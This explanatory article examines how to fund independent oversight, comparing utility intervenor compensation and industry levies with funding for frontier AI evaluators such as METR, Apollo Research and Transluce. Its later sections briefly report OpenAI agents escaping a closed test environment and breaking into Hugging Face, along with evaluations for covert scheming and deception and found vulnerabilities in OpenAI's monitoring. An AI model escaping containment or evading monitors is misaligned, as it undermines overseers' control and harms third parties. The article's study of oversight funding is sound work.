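# Intervenor Compensation and Industry Levies as Ways to Fund Independent AI Oversight

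## What are intervenor compensation and oversight levies?

Intervenor compensation and oversight levies are two ways of paying for outside scrutiny of an industry. Intervenor compensation reimburses a public-interest group for some or all of the cost of the lawyers and experts it uses in a regulator's proceeding. An oversight levy is a compulsory charge on an industry's firms that funds a body to inspect them or to represent the people they affect. Several US states compensate intervenors in cases about electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, and a levy finances the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies. Writers on AI policy have proposed related arrangements for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

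The problem that both funding methods address is clear in a rate case, the trial-like proceeding in which a commission decides how much a utility may charge. In February 2025, Florida Power & Light (FPL), which serves more than six million customer accounts, asked Florida's Public Service Commission for a revenue increase of $1,544.8 million for 2026 and another of $927.4 million for 2027. Fuentes (2025), testifying for the company, put the cost of arguing the case at $5.0 million, mostly for outside experts, consultants and lawyers, and asked the commission to let FPL recover that sum from its customers.

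Three residents' groups opposed the company: the Environmental Confederation of Southwest Florida, Florida Rising, and the Florida arm of the League of United Latin American Citizens. Earthjustice, a non-profit legal organisation, represented them. FPL (2025) counted more than 3,000 written questions and requests for documents from 13 intervening parties, and more than 30 depositions. Under the company's request, members of the residents' groups who buy its electricity would help pay for its lawyers, while the groups had to fund their own side from other sources. The commission later approved a settlement between the company and some of the parties. The groups' lawyer criticises the settlement in Food & Water Watch's *DeSantis’ PSC Approves FPL Rate Hike, Largest in U.S. History*.

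FPL's request was an ordinary one. As Bolgiano (2025), in *Rate Case Expense*, found in a survey of 52 jurisdictions, customers almost everywhere in the US pay the legal bills that utilities run up in litigating against them, and usually they pay whether the utility wins or loses. Connecticut is an exception and allows no recovery. The mechanism is the formula by which commissions set rates:

R = O + D + T + (RB × r)

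R is the revenue that the utility may collect, O its operating expenses, D depreciation, T taxes, RB the rate base (roughly, what the company has invested, less depreciation) and r the permitted rate of return. Staff of the Missouri Public Service Commission define rate case expense as the extra cost that a utility incurs directly in applying to change its general rates. This expense goes into O, so each extra dollar of it adds a dollar to R. FPL also wanted RB to include the part of the expense that it had not yet charged to customers, so that this part would earn a return. Spread over six million accounts, $5.0 million comes to less than a dollar each, which hardly anyone would notice on a bill, but a residents' group would feel the burden of raising the same amount from its members.

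People disagree about whether this is fair. Florida's Office of Public Counsel, a state office that represents ratepayers, wanted the commission to exclude the whole $5.0 million because it had concluded that the company deserved no rate increase for 2026. Fuentes replied that FPL cannot change its rates without going through the commission's procedure, so the cost of that procedure is a cost of doing business. Fuentes also argued that a reasonable expense does not become unreasonable because the commission grants less than the company asked for. Bolgiano, an energy lawyer, accepts that utilities may recover the prudent costs of providing service. But he objects that recovery seldom depends on the merits of the utility's case, which encourages weak arguments at other people's expense.

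### Intervenors, compensation and levies

An intervenor is a person or group, other than the regulator or the regulated firm, that formally takes part in a regulatory proceeding. The regulator decides who qualifies. In the case behind the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Application of Kentucky Utilities Company for an Adjustment* (2026), the commission admitted the state's attorney general, an association of industrial customers, the Sierra Club, a coalition of residents' and solar groups, Walmart, Kroger and the US Department of Defense, among others, and turned away one individual. The company answered several rounds of written questions from intervenors, and some intervenors had to answer questions too. Intervenors could also file briefs and choose whether to join a settlement, and three did not join the one the company reached. Other members of the public could speak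 at four meetings or send written comments. Most of these comments opposed any rate increase, but public comments do not oblige the company to produce documents.

Walmart can pay its own lawyers, and so can the Department of Defense. Compensation programmes exist for parties that cannot. NARUC's *State Approaches to Intervenor Compensation* (2021), a white paper for the national association of state utility regulators, describes intervenor compensation as reimbursing individuals or groups for the costs of their involvement in regulatory proceedings. Most states already have a public advocate of some kind, like Florida's, but the white paper observes that such offices do not argue for the particular concerns of individual groups and often lack the resources to take a full part in every case. Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026), in *Powering Participation*, count thirteen states with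 active programmes and seven more that have the legal authority for one but do not use it. Florida and Kentucky are in neither group. (Their report comes from the Environmental Defense Fund, which supports community groups in utility cases, and Gridworks, and it favours such programmes.)

Programmes differ most in the timing of the funding decision. An after-the-fact award is decided once the proceeding is over and someone has judged the intervenor's work. California uses this method and requires a "substantial contribution", which means the work must have substantially assisted the decision-maker, for instance by supplying evidence or an argument that shaped the ruling. The California Legislature also wants the programme to avoid participation that merely duplicates another party's. An up-front grant is decided on an application made before or during the proceeding, but the money often arrives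 after the grant is approved. In Indiana, for example, the intervenor learns at the start how much it may spend, then submits receipts for lawyers and expert witnesses and is reimbursed within thirty days. Massachusetts will advance up to 20% of a grant to an applicant that shows good cause and significant financial hardship.

A levy is a compulsory charge on the firms of an industry, earmarked for overseeing it or for representing the people it affects. Many levies are pro rata assessments, which divide a fixed total among the payers by some measure of size. Michigan finances its intervenor grants this way, from a fund that offers up to $2.1 million a year. The law sorts energy utilities into classes by size and then works out each company's payment:

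payment = amount due from the class × (the company's residential revenue ÷ the residential revenue of all companies in the class)

A company with 40% of the residential revenue in its class pays 40% of what the class owes. If one company's revenue shrinks, the others pay the difference, so the fund stays the same size.

In a pooled fund, firms pay into a common pot, and someone other than the firms selects the inspectors and pays them from it. The law may require firms to contribute, or they may agree to do so. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund for AI, run by a non-profit organisation and financed mostly by the leading companies.

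### Frontier developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, though each statute sets its own thresholds. Several of these companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they manage the dangers of their most advanced models. A framework typically lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It also describes how the company tests for those abilities and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

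The company that writes the framework also tests its own models and decides whether the results allow it to release them, which it expects to earn money from doing. Koivula and Tlaie, who work at organisations concerned with AI risk, argue that this self-assessment is not enough, and many developers partly agree. Signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul, pledged to support outside evaluations and red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names situations in which a developer must obtain an independent assessment. Outside testers need deep access to a model, but developers have good reason to protect their trade secrets and prevent theft of the model. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure testing environments and encrypted methods of analysis as a partial answer.

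### Evaluators and watchdogs

An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models or checks a developer's safety practices. It spends its money on researchers, computing power and security, and much of its work depends on the developer giving it access to the model. A watchdog is an organisation that represents a public interest before regulators, legislators or the public. It spends mainly on staff who can read and respond to long filings. In *Ratepayers Spend Millions to Save Billions on Utilities*, Sforza lists 12 attorneys and five policy analysts on the staff of The Utility Reform Network, a California group that intervenes in utility cases. Some organisations are both evaluators and watchdogs, but the two kinds of work need different funding.

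An evaluator's report is useful only if readers believe its findings don't depend on who paid for it. Koivula and Tlaie list several things that can undermine that belief: regular contracts from a single company, shares in the company, bonuses tied to its results, and the prospect of a job there later. A watchdog is known to argue for one side, so it has no such neutrality to protect, but it may stop speaking out or drop cases that would annoy its funders.

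A funding method that suits watchdogs may therefore suit evaluators badly, and the reverse. Under California's test, a party earns compensation by assisting the decision-maker, which makes sense for a watchdog that came to argue for a result. An evaluator might spend months on a model, find nothing wrong and change no decision, yet the work would still have been worth paying for. A fee from the developer is a normal way to pay for a technical test, but it would be a strange way to pay a watchdog that opposes the developer.

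### Four questions about any funding scheme

For any of these arrangements, one can ask who pays, who sets the amount, who chooses the recipient, and who can cut off the money.

The party that pays intervenor compensation may not bear its final cost. NARUC noted in a presentation of its findings that taxpayers fund none of the state programmes. Utilities pay the intervenor directly or pay into a fund, then usually recover the money from customers. In California they recover the full amount. Indiana is unusual because it funds awards from a trust that received $3 million from a 1997 utility settlement, rather than from taxes or rates. The annual awards roughly follow the trust's income. AI developers set their own prices, so how much of a levy they passed on to customers would depend on competition.

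States differ widely in how much compensation they allow. Westbrook and colleagues report that California has no cap on what one intervenor may receive. Connecticut limits its programme to $1.2 million a year, $300,000 per case and $100,000 per participant in a case. Idaho allows $40,000 per proceeding, shared among all intervenors, regardless of the size of the case. FPL's estimate of its own costs in Florida was 125 times that amount. Eligibility rules can matter more than caps. Colorado has had a compensation statute since 1996, but regulators there told Westbrook and colleagues that its criteria are so demanding that no request has ever succeeded.

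In California, administrative law judges at the commission choose who receives compensation. An independent five-member board chooses in Michigan, and in Illinois the commission chooses on the advice of an outside consultant. Oregon leaves the details to agreements between energy companies and intervenors, which the commission must approve. In Wisconsin the commissioners decide, and advocates there complained to Westbrook and colleagues that some commissioners had counted environmental groups as representatives of the public interest and others had not, depending on their politics.

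The party that can cut off the money is often not the one that pays. Wisconsin's commission can rescind an award at any time, although the money is not its own. Michigan's utilities pay for grants but cannot stop them by withholding their share. A funder can also end support without a formal decision, by not renewing a contract or letting a grant run out.

The table gives the usual answers for seven devices, though particular schemes depart from them.

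| Device | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who chooses the recipient | Who can cut the money off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract with the firm | The firm under scrutiny | The firm and the contractor, by negotiation | The firm | The firm |
| Voluntary industry pool | Member firms | The members, by agreement | The pool's administrator | Any member, for its own share |
| Compulsory levy | Every firm that the law covers | The legislature, or a regulator under a formula | A regulator or board that the law names | The legislature, and sometimes the regulator |
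| After-the-fact award | The firm in the proceeding, and then its customers | The regulator, after reviewing the claim | The regulator, from among the intervenors | The regulator, claim by claim; the legislature |
| Up-front grant | Usually firms, through a fund or directly, and then their customers | The legislature or regulator through a cap, then the grant-maker | A board or the regulator, on application | The grant-maker; the legislature |
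| General taxation | Taxpayers | The legislature, in the budget | A government agency | The legislature or the government |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Donors | Donors |

The rows can be combined, because some raise money and others distribute it. Michigan raises money by a levy and distributes it as up-front grants. Koivula and Tlaie would raise most of their money from the leading AI companies, with philanthropy as a supplement, and have the fund choose and pay the evaluators so that no developer could pick its own. But unless a law made the contributions compulsory, a developer that disliked the results could stop paying in.

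## Who pays for outside scrutiny of frontier AI now?

Most of the organisations that test frontier models from outside are small non-profits, and the best known, METR, is funded mainly by donations. Other evaluators are businesses funded by contracts or investors, and some governments run publicly funded testing institutes. Developers contribute free access to their models. They also decide who can use a model before its release, so most outside testing at that stage requires their agreement.

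### METR's donors and its free tokens

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. It began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, and became independent in 2023. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, including about $17 million for METR.

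METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing cited in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months. That is about five times the 2024 total, but METR's yearly income has not necessarily grown fivefold, because commitments may pay out over several years. The commitments are still far more than METR had been asking for. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could usefully spend about $5 million in 2026.

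METR's donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also funds it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI. METR states on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Without the rule on employees, people whose wealth depends on a developer could fund the organisation that examines it.

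METR accepts free tokens from developers, in an amount it describes as significant. Tokens are the fragments of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of a model. METR spends them on evaluations, research and engineering, so the developers are in effect covering part of its running costs. If they stopped, METR could pay the ordinary price for models on public sale, but it could not buy access to unreleased models, even with larger donations. For the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

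Evaluators also can't always hire quickly when they have more money. METR has to compete with developers on pay because it recruits people who might otherwise work for them, as its chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in her *quick takes* on an online forum. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that she was still struggling to find enough researchers in 2026, after the fundraising. CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

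### Investors, contracts and governments

Vals AI is a for-profit evaluator that builds benchmarks to measure how well models do the work of particular industries. It announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, and its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Venture investors expect a profit, so the evaluators they fund must eventually find customers, and developers are obvious ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the same CNBC report whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after it published something unfavourable. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, fears that evaluators who need developers' business will start "rubber-stamping" unless government oversees them.

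Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, tests Anthropic's safeguards and assesses whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic justified paying for the work by saying it was important and urgent, but wrote that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources".

Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its other business with Anthropic is a more serious problem. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone who examines a developer from the inside should have no other significant commercial business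 with it. Accenture would not meet that standard even if someone else paid for its evaluations.

Governments pay for testing out of general taxation. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce it set up in 2023, which later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These starting sums don't show what the institutes spend today. No developer can cut off this money, but both institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models before release, as Founders Pledge (2026), an adviser to donors, points out. The European AI Office is in a stronger position because it gained binding enforcement powers over frontier developers in August 2026.

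The industry also has a small voluntary fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, announced an AI Safety Fund to give grants to independent researchers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists promised it a total of more than $10 million, about a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

### The pledges of September 2026

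In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and another outside researcher to write a report on what had happened. METR took no payment. The team had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and it faced so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers themselves rated the judgement of those agents as significantly worse than a human's. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

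On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. At the end of the month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC noted that it remained open how the outsiders would be funded, what they would see and whom they would report to.

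Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

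UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR so far in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. In the bottom tier, groups such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish the results.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's stated criteria for an evaluator include independence, meaning that it holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion, apart from the free tokens. Operational independence is harder to claim for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers, and that Anthropic could ask to leave. Accenture has a contract and a joint business with Anthropic,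 so it is hard to see how it meets the financial criterion.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI had published its own expectations for assessors in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they consisted of four areas to examine and seven principles to follow, and included time to fix problems before an assessor publishes. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

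Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI must also approve each team member and decides on any request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and under the agreement it cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

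Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the conditions of the arrangement at length. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

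Goodfire's position is closer to a supplier's. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire rejected the idea.

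Several researchers complained that the assessors' access fell short of what Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Zvi welcomes the assessments as a first step, but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

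### Dependence without payment

METR accepts no money from Anthropic or OpenAI, but the two companies give it very different access. At Anthropic, it can examine risks, incidents and safety practices across the company, and Anthropic encourages its staff to treat METR's team like colleagues. At OpenAI, the first assessment covers a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The payer is the same in both cases, so funding cannot explain the difference in access, which each developer decided for itself.

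An evaluator that charges nothing could still lose future work by writing a harsh report. METR's next assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope, and Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment in early 2027, the details of which remain open. One case so far is somewhat reassuring. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which it and Redwood Research found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI still named METR as an assessor the following month. But a single case is weak evidence, particularly because OpenAI was under heavy public pressure to admit outsiders at the time.

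Evaluators also rely on employees being willing to speak to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals could limit what an evaluator learns even where its contract allows interviews.

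Critics of METR object more to its personal ties than to its contracts. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its main funders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken an interest in AI risk. METR's ban on money from developers and their employees does not address this criticism, because people who leave a developer can keep their friends and opinions. METR also could not easily stop hiring them, because few other people know how frontier companies train their models. An oversight body funded by a compulsory levy would face the same shortage of qualified staff. METR's policy is to reduce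 conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on the companies.

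## Why might paying outsiders improve regulation?

### Ten dollars each

Suppose a utility overcharges ten million customers by $10 each, or $100 million in total. Hiring a lawyer and an expert would cost $1 million and give an even chance of recovering the money. Customers as a group would spend $1 million for an expected $50 million, but a customer who paid the whole bill would spend $1 million for an expected $5. Splitting the bill would cost each customer only ten cents, but it would probably still fail, because every customer would get the refund whether or not they contributed, and no single contribution would decide whether the case went ahead. The utility has the full $100 million at stake, so it has a strong incentive to hire lawyers.

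In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) put this reasoning in general form. Rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is, unless someone compels them or offers each a separate reward for contributing. Olson called these groups "latent" and gave three reasons why larger groups find it harder to act. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, it becomes less likely that a few members would gain enough to pay for everyone, and the cost of organising rises. In *collective action*, an economics dictionary entry, Olson (2008) observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for consumers.

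Large groups that do organise usually have what Olson called selective incentives, which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Unions can make membership a condition of employment, and American farm organisations deduct their dues from the rebates that farmers get from cooperatives. Ratepayers have nothing similar, but public funding can supply a substitute. A levy that a utility recovers through its rates works like a small tax, collecting the ten cents from everyone. An award made after a case gives the group that brought it a payment on top of the refund that all customers share.

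Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), an opinion piece, claims that the web has made organising so easy that Olson's analysis is wrong. Organising is certainly easier now, but people who don't pay still get the refund. Olson also accepted that people will do things that take almost no effort or money, such as signing a petition. That fits the many public comments in Kentucky's rate case, which cost far less than an expert witness. Olson conceded a more serious limitation, which is that his theory offers little insight into philanthropic lobbies, whose supporters give for the benefit of others. Donors do keep some watchdogs going. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that consumers will have some representation, but too little.

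### The regulator's dilemma

Even if customers can't organise, they have a regulator whose job is to protect them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite tried to explain why that may not be enough, first in *Tripartism* (1991) and then at greater length in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). One of them had headed Australia's federation of consumer organisations. They start with John Scholz's game about a firm that emits sulphur. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules. The regulator can overlook technical breaches by a firm that is really cutting pollution, or insist on every rule. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and the firm's yearly costs, including any penalties.

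| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

If the firm and the regulator meet only once, evading saves the firm $1 million and being strict lets the regulator remove 25 more tons, whatever the other side does. They end up removing 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

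Repeated meetings offer a way out. The regulator can play "tit for tat", staying flexible while the firm complies and turning strict when it evades. Cooperation can last only if both sides care enough about the future, and *Tripartism* gives the conditions, which come from the political scientist Robert Axelrod:

δ > (T − R) ÷ (T − P) and δ > (T − R) ÷ (R − S)

δ is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round, allowing for the chance that there won't be a next round. R is a player's payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T when it defects against a cooperating partner, and S when it cooperates with a defecting one. For the regulator, R is 100 tons, P is 75, T is 125 and S is 50, so each fraction equals 25 ÷ 50, or one half. The firm's costs also give one half, so each side must value the next round more than half as much as the present one.

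The long relationships that make cooperation possible also make it easier for a firm to win over its regulator. Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky studied 96 Australian regulatory agencies and found that they were less inclined to prosecute when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back regularly, and recruited many of those inspectors from that industry. This reluctance could be a sign of healthy cooperation or of capture. Agencies often rotate inspectors to prevent capture, but rotation also breaks up the relationships that tit for tat depends on.

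### How capture works in the model

Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as a matter of degree. A captured regulator gives some weight, α, to the firm's payoff:

captured payoff = (1 − α) × the regulator's own payoff + α × the firm's payoff

At α = 0 the regulator cares only about its public task, and at α = 1 it wants exactly what the firm wants. If each side's four outcomes in the table are scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), strict enforcement against an evading firm scores 2 for both sides, so its value to the regulator is 2 whatever α is. Flexibility toward an evading firm scores 1 for the regulator and 4 for the firm, so its weighted value to the regulator is 1 + 3α. This exceeds 2 when α is above one third, and the regulator then lets evasion go unpunished.

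The harm from capture depends on what would have happened without it. If the two sides would have cooperated, capture saves the firm $1 million and adds 50 tons of sulphur to the air. Ayres and Braithwaite call this inefficient capture. If the two sides would have fought, capture saves the firm $2 million and adds 25 tons, so the net effect depends on how much damage the sulphur does. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "zero-sum" capture, and they think it is usually harmful and always unfair to firms that obey the law.

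Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a beneficial kind of capture. A regulator that gives some weight to the firm's costs may stop harassing a firm that complies, and the two can then cooperate instead of fighting, which removes 25 more tons and saves $1 million. But with the scores above, the regulator stops harassing compliant firms only when α passes one third, and at that point it also stops punishing evaders, so a firm with that much influence would evade. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want a professional culture in which colleagues disapprove of both unreasonable enforcement and leniency towards cheats. They consider leniency the more common failing, since a third of the agencies in the Australian study had not prosecuted anyone in three years.

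### Adding a third player

Tripartism makes a public-interest group a full participant in enforcement alongside the regulator and the firm. Ayres and Braithwaite would give the group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. With these powers, the group can act when the regulator won't, so a firm that wants to evade the rules safely must win over the group as well.

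Evading regulation costs a firm more when several groups can each start enforcement, because the firm has to win over all of them as well as the regulator. If winning over the regulator costs L and each of N groups costs the same, the total is (N + 1) × L, while the gain from evasion stays the same. Suppose evasion would earn the firm $5 million and L is $2 million. Capturing only the regulator leaves a profit of $3 million, but capturing the regulator and two groups costs $6 million, more than the firm would gain. Ayres and Braithwaite add that some activists cannot be bought at any price, so money spent on the others would be wasted.

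The cost only doubles in the version they generally prefer, in which the state or a council of groups selects a single group to take part. Including many groups would slow decisions down, so they rely on competition for the one seat to keep the chosen group honest. The idea comes from the economics of contestable markets, where a firm with no current rivals keeps its prices low for fear of attracting one. Similarly, a group that sells out gives its members reason to replace its leaders or found a rival. This works only if ordinary members can find out about their leaders' deals and a challenger has a real chance of taking the seat.

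A group can have some influence without taking every seat it is offered. In the early 1980s the Australian consumers' federation could staff only about 50 standard-setting committees at a time. It declined some other invitations but asked for the minutes and drafts, which *Tripartism* describes as a signal that it might still step in. The political scientist Ross Cheit doubts this kind of argument because he thinks actual participation matters, rather than the potential to participate.

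In this theory, outsiders need money because legal rights do little for a group that can't afford to use them. Ayres and Braithwaite say that tripartism will fail where the weaker party has neither a power base nor a source of information, and they suggest that the state pay for technical consultants and legal help. But their model concerns the enforcement of existing rules, whereas a rate case decides what the rule will be, and they concede that one group would be too narrow a basis for making rules. The model therefore supports intervenor compensation in rate cases only by analogy, though the collective-action argument applies to them directly.

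### When a zealous group makes things worse

A group that can override a lenient regulator can also override a sensible one. If the firm complies and the regulator is flexible, but the group sues over a technical breach and wins, the firm's costs rise from $2 million to $4 million. The firm then has little reason to cooperate next time, and both sides may settle into the worst routine, 75 tons at $3 million. Adding groups both deters capture and increases this risk, because any one of them can disrupt cooperation between the firm and the regulator.

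Ayres and Braithwaite take the danger of zealotry seriously. Some activists enjoy playing the hero, and a group that raises money through conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. But Ayres and Braithwaite think excluding groups makes zealotry worse. A group left out of negotiations can't tell a compliant firm from an evasive one, so it can't reward compliance. If it also expects never to be consulted again, it has good reason to take whatever victory it can get now. A permanent seat in the negotiations and full information would remove both problems. A group that still attacked a compliant firm would have to persuade a judge against the evidence of both the firm and the regulator.

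A group can also be useful without being moderate. Suppose the law requires the removal of 100 tons, the firm bargains for 80, and the regulator asks for 100. If they split the difference, the result is 90. If a group as powerful as the firm then demands 130, and the outcome falls midway between the group's demand and the firm's, the result is 105, which is closer to the law. The group moves the result further from the law than 90 only if it demands more than 140, overshooting the legal standard by more than twice as much as the firm undershoots it.

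Ayres and Braithwaite had little evidence, and it was mixed. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 US states and found it less effective where labour was more involved. However, he measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers may complain more because enforcement is poor. Joseph Rees studied joint committees of managers and workers that oversaw safety on US work sites. The committees settled most problems quickly and by common sense, often without consulting the regulations, but in serious disputes the managers sometimes just announced the answer and the workers gave way. That suggests weakness may be a bigger problem than zeal in such groups, which strengthens the case for funding them.

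### Can paid advocates be trusted?

Paid advocates may serve themselves by using a group to start a political career or by choosing cases that bring in fees. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on members to notice this, but if Olson is right, the members won't bother. Someone with $10 at stake has no more reason to read committee minutes than to pay for a lawyer. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that only a few people need to read them. In the Australian federation, some staff, executives and former representatives read the reports, and this was occasionally enough to get a representative removed. Such scrutiny is plausible in an established federation, but less so in a small group with a paid lawyer and a mailing list. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and expresses doubt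 that their proposals would make regulation serve the general welfare any better.

Capture of the advocates is harder to rule out when the regulator controls their funding. The model assumes that the firm must win over each group separately. But if the regulator decides whether the group gets paid, a firm that has captured the regulator may get the group's silence for little extra. The cost of capture would then fall from 2L back towards L. A group also needs to be free to embarrass the regulator, which is difficult when the regulator will soon review its claim for fees. The theory therefore supports having an independent board control the money or a fixed formula determine the payments.

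Duplication is partly the purpose of tripartism. A group that repeats the regulator's work can expose capture, but its work is mostly wasted if the regulator is honest, and nobody knows in advance which will be true. Refusing to pay for duplication saves money but can discourage groups from checking the regulator's work. Outsiders may also know things the staff don't. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a nursing home that promises to stop serving cold food, where the inspector visits once a year but the residents eat every day.

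They conceded that consultation takes time and money, but argued that leaving a group out can cost more later. For example, a firm may agree a pollution plan with the regulator and install the equipment, and then an environmental group may learn of the plan and force the regulator to demand something else. However, they had not compared the costs of regulation with and without a third party, and they said tripartism needed local trials before anyone adopted it.

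### Does the argument extend to evaluators?

Olson's reasoning applies fairly well to organisations that test AI models. A published warning about a dangerous model helps everyone the model might harm, including people who paid nothing for the test, so voluntary payments will tend to fall short. Philanthropists can fill some of the gap, as the donations to METR show, and this is consistent with Olson's concession about philanthropic lobbies.

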